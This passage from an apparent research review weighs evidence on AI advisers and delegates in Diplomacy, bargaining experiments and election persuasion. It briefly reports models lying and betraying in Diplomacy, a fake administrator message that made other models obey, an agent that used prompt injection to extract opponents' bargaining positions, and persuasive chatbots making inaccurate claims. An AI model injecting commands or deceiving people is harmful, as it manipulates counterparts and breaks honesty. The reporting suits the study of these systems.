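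Novices seem to have gained the most. Gu and colleagues report that novices with advice reached the level of veterans. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, compared with three or four in a typical game. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. No matching group of novices played whole games without help, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

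Even so, Cicero won eight of the 12 games. The human players could get advice from the same system, at least on most turns, but they still did not match it. One reason must be that they followed so little of the advice, though they were sometimes right to ignore it. In one game, a human player took Warsaw from Russia as Italy and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested replies that shifted the blame. The player ignored Russia, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and kept the city. PHOLUS could also recommend attacking a country that its user hoped to befriend. Players complained that it was short-sighted when the position depended on how allies would work together, which is a serious weakness in an adviser for coalition politics.

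Good players may also refuse advice that is better than their own judgement. Zijlstra played against Diplodocus, a Meta program for the version of Diplomacy without conversation. As Germany it built a navy and left its western border weak, which worked because French players rarely took the opportunity to attack. He borrowed some of the program's ideas, which for a long time helped him match its results in a tournament. But he would not play the full German opening, even though he suspected it would improve his average, because he hated the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. A party leader would have a stronger reason to be cautious than a Diplomacy player, because a failed gamble could end their career.

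### Language models at the table

PHOLUS inherited Cicero's language model, which was small even in 2022. Newer models can play the whole game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025; peer-reviewed version published March 2026), Duffy, Paech and colleagues gave general-purpose models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, and had each one play France 20 times against six copies of a small open model. Larger models generally did better, though the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid, and the uncertainty ranges of many models overlapped.

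OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 were two of the best models. Other players stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew. Scores added together years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. When players could talk, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be chance. When they couldn't, o3 won by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendships held it back because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Obligations to friends can constrain politicians in the same way, but twenty games per model are too few to confirm that this explains o3's results.

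In another experiment, a model played Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and had one round of talks to improve its relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. So did a fake administrator's message ordering the other models to obey, which more than doubled the change in attitude. This is weak evidence about persuading people, because the listeners were all copies of one small model and no human diplomat would follow an order from a pretend administrator. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) describes an informal contest in which the most successful models also lied to and betrayed the others.

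Their conversation still differed from that of human players. When Li and colleagues gave language models situations from real games, the models used a different mix of tactics than people did, and training them on human messages narrowed the difference. The difference may matter more for a delegate than for an adviser, because an adviser's user can rewrite a draft that sounds wrong.

Simple strategic advice helped one weak player a lot. When Duffy and colleagues changed the instructions for the small model Devstral-Small, telling it to attack and to stop leaving its units idle, its wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten. But the model had been making an obvious mistake, which is when advice helps most. No one has published a version of the PHOLUS experiment with a 2026 model as the adviser, so the best measurement of advice in Diplomacy still comes from a four-year-old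 system.

### What the game leaves out

Diplomacy players in an online league are often strangers who meet for a few hours. Zijlstra thought players should lie sparingly because each lie makes the victim less trusting, but that lost trust matters only until the game ends. The Centre leader in the invented parliament will still be negotiating with the same Conservatives in ten years. A betrayal would therefore harm her more than it harms a player, and a record of keeping her word would help her more.

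A political leader can also rely on institutions. Nobody can enforce a promise in Diplomacy, whereas parties can publish a coalition agreement, give a partner control of a ministry or write a concession into law. Some deals that would collapse in the game can therefore survive in a parliament. But courts, constitutions and upper houses can also block her.

Diplomacy has no public either. A player's armies always obey, and no party conference can reject an alliance or replace the player who made it. Persuading the Turkish player is enough to get the Turkish army, but the Social Democrats' leader could be persuaded and still not deliver 45 votes.

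The rules and the goal of Diplomacy never change. The game ends when a player controls eighteen centres, so the winner doesn't have to govern or hold on to power afterwards. A politician who wins an election might change the electoral system, and one who loses might go to court, call a strike or wait for the next election.

All seven players also begin with almost equal forces and can see every unit on the board, but they hide their intentions from each other. In politics, contenders are often unsure of each other's strength, as Russia and Japan were in 1904, and some start with a hundred times the money of others. Cicero's results as Austria show that better planning can overcome a bad position among rough equals, but no game of Diplomacy starts with one player outnumbered forty to one.

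Meta could train Cicero as it did because many thousands of people had played Diplomacy on one website, leaving a record of their private messages and the moves that followed. Nobody has published a similar record for coalition talks.

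## AI negotiators and advisers measured against people

Bargaining experiments measure something close to a coalition deal, in which each side gains by exchanging things that they value differently, though the experiments have no armies and little room for betrayal. In most of them, AI delegates bargain with other AI delegates. In the most direct test of advice, Zhu and colleagues ran an Advisor, a Coach and a Delegate on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

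### Advice in a trading game

The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another valued them at 90, both could gain if the first sold blue chips to the second for green ones. Players took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green, and each made three proposals. The other two decided privately whether to accept, and if both said yes, a random draw picked which one made the trade. Players who gained more received larger bonuses.

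The researchers know all the private values, so they can calculate the largest total gain that trading could produce and the share of it that each group achieved. In an earlier study, groups without any AI achieved 53.7% of the possible gain. Each new group played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. Players could use the AI or ignore it on any turn, and the others couldn't tell which.

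| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Chance of so large a change if the help did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points | 89% |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 51% |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 3% |

The other 21% of players preferred no AI at all. People liked the Advisor best, while groups gained most with the Delegate, but the second finding is shaky. Testing three kinds of help raises the chance of a fluke, and when Zhu and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.10.

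The Advisor's poor result is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +8 points. In simulated games where the AI played all three seats, groups achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, 5.8 points more than people did. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an adviser that adds nothing from one that passes on the AI's entire lead. Oddly, the Delegate's gain was larger than 5.8 points, even though players delegated only about half of their offers. Luck may explain part of this, or the new players may have differed from those in the earlier study.

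### What people did with the advice

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Advisor's result to a "human filter". Players in Advisor games asked for help with 55% of their offers and sent 71% of the suggestions unchanged. When they edited a suggestion, 49% of the edits made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger. Coaching changed even less. Only 30.5% of players altered an offer after the Coach commented on it, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

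The edits probably cost players little money, because on average they removed about half a chip from trades of 12 or 13. Players lost more on the turns when they didn't ask for help. Their offers on those turns averaged about 10 chips, and in Advisor games the two traders together earned $2.68 from each one accepted, compared with $3.20 from an accepted AI offer.

But players with a Delegate also made about half of their offers themselves, and these earned $3.11. The AI's own offers earned almost the same in both kinds of game. The gap between Advisor and Delegate therefore comes mostly from offers made without AI, so a human filter can't easily explain it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bolder offers improved the market for everybody. Yet the Advisor games showed no such effect, with almost as many accepted AI offers (158, against 160 in the Delegate games). The researchers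 concede that good bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was to give up control.

The same doubt applies to the study's most striking result, that people who made no AI offers in Delegate games gained 21.6% more than people in games without AI. If delegates had no effect on these players, the chance of a difference that large would be 5%, or 16% after correction. These players also did slightly better than those in the same games who used their delegates.

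If that result is real, it is a problem for anyone hoping to dominate others with AI, because a large share of the improvement in the group score, which adds up all three players' gains, went to people who hadn't used the AI. All the players also had access to the same help, so the experiment didn't test what happens when only one player has an adviser.

Other conditions also made the advice hard to use. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, the AI took more than ten of those seconds to reply, and nobody told them how well it played. The Centre leader in the invented parliament would have days to consider a suggestion and could learn from experience when to trust the AI. She might also have better reasons than the players to soften a clever offer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the even, one-for-one swaps people tend to propose help to build trust, which matters little in a game that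 ends within the hour.

### How far ahead of people the models were

A lead of 5.8 points is modest for a system that the researchers call "super-human" at this game. The earlier results for people come from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which 216 participants played the trading game and groups of AI agents then played with the same starting chips. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the possible gain, while agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, reached at most 62%.

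A purpose-built statistical program did much better, with 74% to 80% across the versions of the game. It starts by assuming that every possible set of private values is equally likely. Whenever a player accepts or refuses an offer, the program rules out the values that would make that decision irrational. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. The other players often rejected its offers, but the ones they accepted were worth more.

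A negotiating program can do much better than both people and language models in this game, which counts against the idea that skill soon reaches a ceiling. But the program relies on knowing the rules and the range of possible values, and the Centre leader doesn't have that information about the Conservatives. Qian and colleagues kept people, language models and statistical programs in separate groups, so their study doesn't show how the program would fare against people who found its offers greedy.

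Language models negotiated differently from people even where their totals matched. People proposed swaps that looked fair, and other people often refused them. The language models offered one another generous terms and usually accepted them. This difference matters in politics, where habitual generosity puts a negotiator at a disadvantage if the other side doesn't share it.

Few experiments have people bargain against AI. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, describe one by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The AI reproduced many of the patterns seen when two people negotiate, but needed outside guidance about the lowest profit it should accept. They also cite a study by Kirshner and colleagues, which found AI agents more inclined than people to reach an agreement. This can increase the total gain but also divide it less equally.

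### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have a stronger AI than others. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its AI model, Claude, which belongings they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Each got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in an office chat channel without consulting the employees. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

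Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of the four runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. Among 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another run a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

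People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. That may have been the bigger advantage, because the average participant in the real run made only about five.

Most participants with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 is exactly fair, they rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

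A politician might benefit more from the other side not noticing its losses than from the money, since people who think a deal was fair have no reason to resent the winner. Losses in a coalition deal are harder to hide, because journalists and party members count the ministries and the losing side's own AI adviser could point out what it gave away.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with colleagues, and they had less reason than most people to drive or resist a hard bargain. The experiment had no human negotiators, so it shows only that Opus did better than Haiku. The agents also made the deals on the participants' behalf. If they had only advised, the owner of the bicycle could have turned down $38.

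Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Buyers who gave them paid no less than other buyers.

Liang and Xu found a large effect from a different kind of instruction, which told each agent how quickly a delayed deal would lose value. In July 2026 they published results from 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. A buyer who knew how well a product would sell bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. These patience instructions accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the two sides divided the gain, which is close to what Rubinstein's model of alternating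 offers would predict.

A company can easily tell its delegate to behave more patiently than the company really is. An adviser can't give a user like the Centre leader the same advantage as easily, because she would have to sit through the delay herself while her members ask when the talks will end.

Stronger models mainly created more value. The strongest tier achieved 98.9% of the possible gain before any loss from delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Who got the larger share depended more on which company had made the model than on how strong it was. When both sides used the same company's models, buyers took 40% of the gain with OpenAI's, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. As a seller against the other companies' best models, Alibaba's strongest kept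 only 27% of the gain.

When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one got more, and swapping which of them was the seller moved the division of the gain by roughly 17 percentage points. But swapping which company's model was the seller moved it by 7 to 18 points, so the bargaining style of a company's models could outweigh their strength. A party that bought a better system than its rivals would still need to check how that system behaves against theirs.

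### Warmth and toughness

Models can differ in negotiating style as well as strength. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, and 253 took part. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and negotiated with all the others over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. A stronger model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

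Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the rental and job talks, where the parties could trade one issue for another, they also earned more points for themselves overall. But in talks that ended in a deal, warm agents got less out of it than cold ones, and dominant agents got more. The researchers compared instructions that people had chosen to write, so warmth may have come with other good habits. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations and reaches the same conclusion.

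An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 40 points. A tough negotiator who takes 30 points but closes only six deals in ten averages 18, while a warm one who takes 22 and closes nine in ten averages 19.8. If the other side has no good alternative and accepts 95% of the time even when treated rudely, the tough negotiator averages 28.5. Jared Curhan, the negotiation researcher who helped to run the competition, also says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Warmth therefore matters most to a politician like the Centre leader, whose partners can leave, and least to somebody who is already powerful.

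The overall winner had instructions to prepare before each negotiation by ranking its goals, setting a limit at which it would walk away, guessing the other side's priorities and comparing several strategies. It reached agreement 81% of the time, and ranked above 99% of agents for the total value created and above 93% for its own share. An AI adviser could easily prepare a person in this way, and a tired party leader might well skip some of these steps without one.

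The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated by placing commands in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, a trick known as prompt injection. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The trick would not work on the Conservative leader, though it might work on her staff's AI system if they pasted the Centre's messages into it.

When Vaccaro and colleagues released their first results, they had collected 1,550 negotiations by 259 people for the part of the competition with human opponents, and were still collecting more. People's ratings of how the talks felt had a correlation of 0.54 with AI agents' ratings. This suggests that people would also respond to warmth, but the correlation is far too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

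### Knowing what the other side wants

A political adviser would most need to be good at forecasting other people's wishes. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that current models can work out a partner's preferences and still fail to benefit from them. They had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. In some runs, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

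The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, and by halfway through the talks informed buyers had correctly identified most of the seller's priorities. But informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 the ideal deal, the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40 when it knew what the buyer wanted, and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Sellers used the information to please buyers but didn't ask for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different car models or interiors, the price differed on average by less than $1,000 depending on which side gave way.

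Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state what it would concede and what it wanted in exchange before making an offer. Agreements became no more efficient, and the share of failed talks among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%.

This does less damage when a system only advises than when it negotiates on someone's behalf. A person who learns that the Conservatives care most about farm policy can probably see that she should ask for something valuable in exchange. But if she also lets the system draft her offers, it may concede farm policy without getting anything in return. The researchers did not give the list to human sellers, so we don't know how much better people would use it than the system did.

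Other studies have found models that reveal too much or concede too soon. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set a seller who would accept no less than $225,000 for a house against a buyer who would pay no more than $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000, the middle of that range. When four small OpenAI models each played both sides, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, o4-mini at about $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. Several of the model sellers revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

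The models bargained badly as sellers, not as buyers. Shah and colleagues also fault the buyers for anchoring at $225,000, but that was the best price a buyer could hope for. The models bargained in much the same way whether the instructions gave them plenty of time and a good alternative or neither. The conclusion that better models do not negotiate better is weak, because all four models were small and cheap.

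Opening offers strongly influence these systems. In the car sales, the first price mentioned predicted the final price far better than how much either side cared about price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when Gemini 1.5 Pro bought a camera. It paid $445 on average when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. Another buyer, GPT-4o-mini, offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and later agreed to pay $480. People rarely retreat from an offer mid-negotiation, because doing so makes their next offer hard to believe.

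A leader who makes her own offers would avoid that last mistake. An adviser could also usefully remind her to name a figure first, although she could learn from any book on negotiation to think about her opening offer.

### Bargaining outside the laboratory

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave the advice in the trading game, is several versions out of date, and even GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Newer models may no longer have the weaknesses of small or older ones, such as revealing their negotiating limits. Finding out whether they have also learned to use what they know about a partner would take a new test, preferably one in which they negotiate with people.

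No one has published a measurement of AI advice in real coalition or peace talks, but companies already use AI in real negotiations. Walmart began using an automated system from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers, and according to Liang and Xu it now covers thousands of them. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that Walmart could not have paid people to negotiate all these contracts individually. The system negotiates on Walmart's behalf, and its success depends partly on Walmart's bargaining power, because a small supplier can't easily replace Walmart as a customer. Walmart had that power before it had the software, but using it on most of these contracts had not been worth anyone's time.

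## Whether better persuasion and campaign advice win elections

Like Walmart, but on a much larger scale, a political party has more voters to talk to than it could ever pay people to reach. AI chatbots can now hold those conversations as the party's delegates, whereas an AI adviser would tell the people running the campaign what to say and to whom. Most of the striking experiments test chatbots, which a politician with only an AI adviser can't use. But these experiments show where AI's advantage over human persuaders comes from, and therefore how much of that advantage a person could gain from an AI's advice.

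### AI against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans in advance to guard against selective reporting. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared every result with a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

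| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group the person came from.

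In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Speed and volume

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To test how much this mattered, the researchers restricted some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The coached debaters then matched the restricted AI (a difference of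 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) but were still 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI.

The coaching tool is the closest these experiments come to an AI adviser, and it seems to have helped only a little. Debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation after using it, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. A novice might gain more, since these debaters were already among the best in the world. Even so, if the AI's advantage had come mainly from choosing better arguments, seeing those arguments should have closed more of the gap.

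The AI's persuasiveness came mostly from the number of claims it made. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false claims.

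A person could recover the speed by pasting in an adviser's drafts, but the experiment disabled copy and paste. A campaign volunteer who approves every message before sending it is still using an adviser, although the approval may not mean much by the hundredth message. Pasting works only in writing, so it would not help a volunteer canvassing door to door. In coalition talks, the Centre leader is unlikely to win over the Social Democrats' leader by making 37 claims in 15 minutes.

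### Opinions and voting intentions

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of the two main candidates before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. This is closer to testing the effect on votes than measuring opinions on policy is. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and all of them knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

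Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. When asked how they would vote if the election were held that day, about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles switched to the AI's candidate. David Rand, a senior author of the study, cautioned that saying you intend to vote for a candidate is not the same as doing so.

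Comparing groups that heard opposite arguments gives similar results. Americans who talked to a pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to a pro-Trump one, and the equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada, the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. The American conversations also made a candidate's existing supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote, but half of them had already put their chance of voting at 100%. The Canadian conversations had no clear overall effect on turnout.

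Conversations in favour of Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when the AI could use facts, and by 2.5 when it was instructed not to. Some of its claims were wrong, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

A larger British study published at the same time, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of similar size differed by more than that, apparently because of the further training OpenAI gave them after their initial training. Telling a model to use plenty of information made it 27% more persuasive than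 simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The researchers took a small open model, which anyone can download, and used a second system to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore catch up with a rival that had a much more expensive system, if it had the data to train the second system. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations for that training.

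Most of the effect fades. In the British study, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference did. When they compared the American groups directly a month or more later, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 points more likely to choose Harris, but there was no longer a corresponding difference for Trump. These estimates are uncertain because fewer people answered the second survey.

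The longest follow-up is the least encouraging for campaigns. In September 2026, researchers went back to participants in the study that had tested AI against debaters, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would have to hold its conversations close to election day or repeat them, and nobody has yet shown whether repetition preserves the effect.

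### What a message adviser could add

Campaign staff decide which arguments to use. The value of an AI that made these choices perfectly would depend on how badly staff choose without it and how much better the best message is than an ordinary one.

People seem to be bad at choosing persuasive political messages. In 2024 the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues asked people who work in politics to predict which messages would change the public's mind, then compared their predictions with the results of survey experiments. The practitioners did barely better than chance. Another 2024 study, by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, examined a large archive of tests that American campaigns had run on their own ads. The ads differed in persuasiveness by a small but useful amount. Common theories of what makes a good ad were poor guides to which would work, so campaigns gained by testing their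 ads.

These findings allow a rough estimate of the limit, although the numbers here are invented. Suppose the average draft of an ad wins over 1 viewer in every 100, and that the drafts' effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of n drafts then wins over, on average,

1 + 0.5 × mₙ

viewers in every 100, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten drafts, mₙ is 1.54 and the best one wins over 1.77. If strategists choose no better than chance, they get 1.00. A campaign that tests all ten in surveys, with results that have a correlation of 0.6 with the ads' true effects, gets 1.46. The perfect adviser therefore improves on chance by 77%, but on a campaign that already tests by only 21%. Writing a hundred drafts instead of ten would raise the best to about 2.25, so ten times the work would add less than another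 half a voter.

An adviser could also write better drafts, making the whole range of messages more persuasive. The evidence for this is thin so far. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a single written message lacks much of what makes chatbots effective. In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

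Tailoring messages to each voter seems to add less than many strategists expect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), personalisation added 0.4 points, and never more than one point with any method. The consultant Sara Fagen, by contrast, predicted at a Harvard event that a campaign would eventually press a button and send 20 million people 20 million different campaigns (Harvard Gazette, *You like Ike*, 2026).

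Fagen also makes a prediction that may matter more: polling firms will build "synthetic" groups of voters, on whom campaigns could test messages without paying for a survey. If these simulations were accurate, small campaigns could afford testing that only rich ones do now. But Hewitt and colleagues concluded that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning ad to many people. Simulations would give a small campaign a better ad but not the money to air it, so they would do little to settle whether cheap advice helps small campaigns compete with rich ones.

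### Paid participants and real voters

In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman examined 49 field experiments on real campaigns' letters, phone calls, visits and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect of this contact on how Americans vote in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Early contact sometimes changed people's minds, but the change had usually faded by election day.

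This is hard to reconcile with chatbots that move one person in ten, but several differences help explain the gap. The first is that survey participants are paid to read the messages and reply, while most voters ignore a campaign that contacts them. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments generally counted everyone a campaign tried to persuade, or at least those it reached amid the distractions of ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the contest with the debaters, accept that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also point out that, in digital media, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

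Participants in an experiment also hear only one side, while voters in a close race hear both for months. By the last week, most of those who could be persuaded have already heard the main arguments. People may agree with a chatbot's argument against their party's tax policy in March and still vote for that party in November.

Persuasion can also affect opinions and behaviour differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and donate money. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got people to act. Filling conversations with information was the best way to change opinions, though it was less effective at prompting action.

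Voters may also penalise a campaign for using AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a study in which people in Britain and the United States imagined being contacted about an issue by a campaigner or a chatbot. It reports a penalty both for using AI and for trying to persuade, though people may react differently to real messages. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. It did worse with people who had been led to see it as politically biased, which a campaign's own chatbot is by design. However, a recent experiment cited by the researchers who tested the debaters found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

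The 49 experiments suggest that forecasters should greatly reduce laboratory effects before using them to predict an election. They don't rule out that chatbots can move real votes, because most of them tested brief contact by letter, phone or visit rather than a long conversation with a well-informed partner.

### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% of strategists and consultants said they regularly used AI for their work, according to the Hindustan Times. Swing Left, a progressive group, asks its volunteers to record voice memos about their doorstep conversations, and AI software analyses hundreds of them to help campaigns adjust their messages. Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in California, had three staff members use AI to write replacements for nearly all of his campaign's paid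 software. He lost, but his defeat is little evidence of how well the software worked.

Campaigns and their allies have spent more than $137 million airing at least 220 ads with AI-generated material, and 88% of that money came from the Republican side. AI made these ads cheaper to produce, but sponsors still had to buy the airtime.

Campaigns use AI to talk to voters directly by text message. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, a company whose system holds such conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, told a reporter he was "personally pretty against AI" but uses chatbots because his campaign wants people to feel that it listens to them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by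 AI* (2026). Many of these systems are meant mainly to learn what voters care about, so they can inform the campaign's advisers as well as persuade voters.

By the companies' own figures, few people who get their texts start a conversation. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people reply to a text, and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. CBS News reported that another firm had sent 3 million texts and held about 35,000 conversations.

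No field experiment from 2026 seems to have measured whether these conversations change votes. The nearest equivalent is an older study of a neutral chatbot. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters access to BallotBot, which used the official voter guide to answer questions about the November 2024 referendums. Access made voters better at answering detailed questions, but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted.

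### A two-point margin

Suppose that the Centre party's candidate is running for mayor against a Conservative in a city with 500,000 registered voters. Turnout is 60%, so 300,000 people vote, and she is behind by 49% to 51%, or 6,000 votes. Every Conservative voter who switches to her cuts that gap by two, so she needs 3,000 switchers to draw level. If she holds N conversations, a share e of the people in them switch, and a share t of those people vote, she gains

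2 × N × e × t

votes on her rival. She begins by texting everyone once. At 1.2 conversations per hundred texts, she gets 6,000 conversations. The table shows what these would be worth at the rates at which people switched in the American and the Canadian and Polish experiments, on the generous assumption that every switcher comes from the Conservatives.

| Share who switch | Votes gained from 6,000 conversations | Conversations needed to draw level |
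|---|---|---|
| 10% (Canada, Poland) | 720 | 50,000 |
| 4% (United States) | 288 | 125,000 |
| 10%, of which a third lasts | 240 | 150,000 |
| 4%, of which a third lasts | 96 | 375,000 |

In the best case, one round of texts closes only 0.24 points of the two-point gap. Getting 50,000 conversations at the same response rate would take more than four million texts, over eight for every registered voter, and people who ignore the early texts are unlikely to reply to later ones. The people who reply may be more likely to vote than average. If all of them voted, the best case would rise to 0.4 points.

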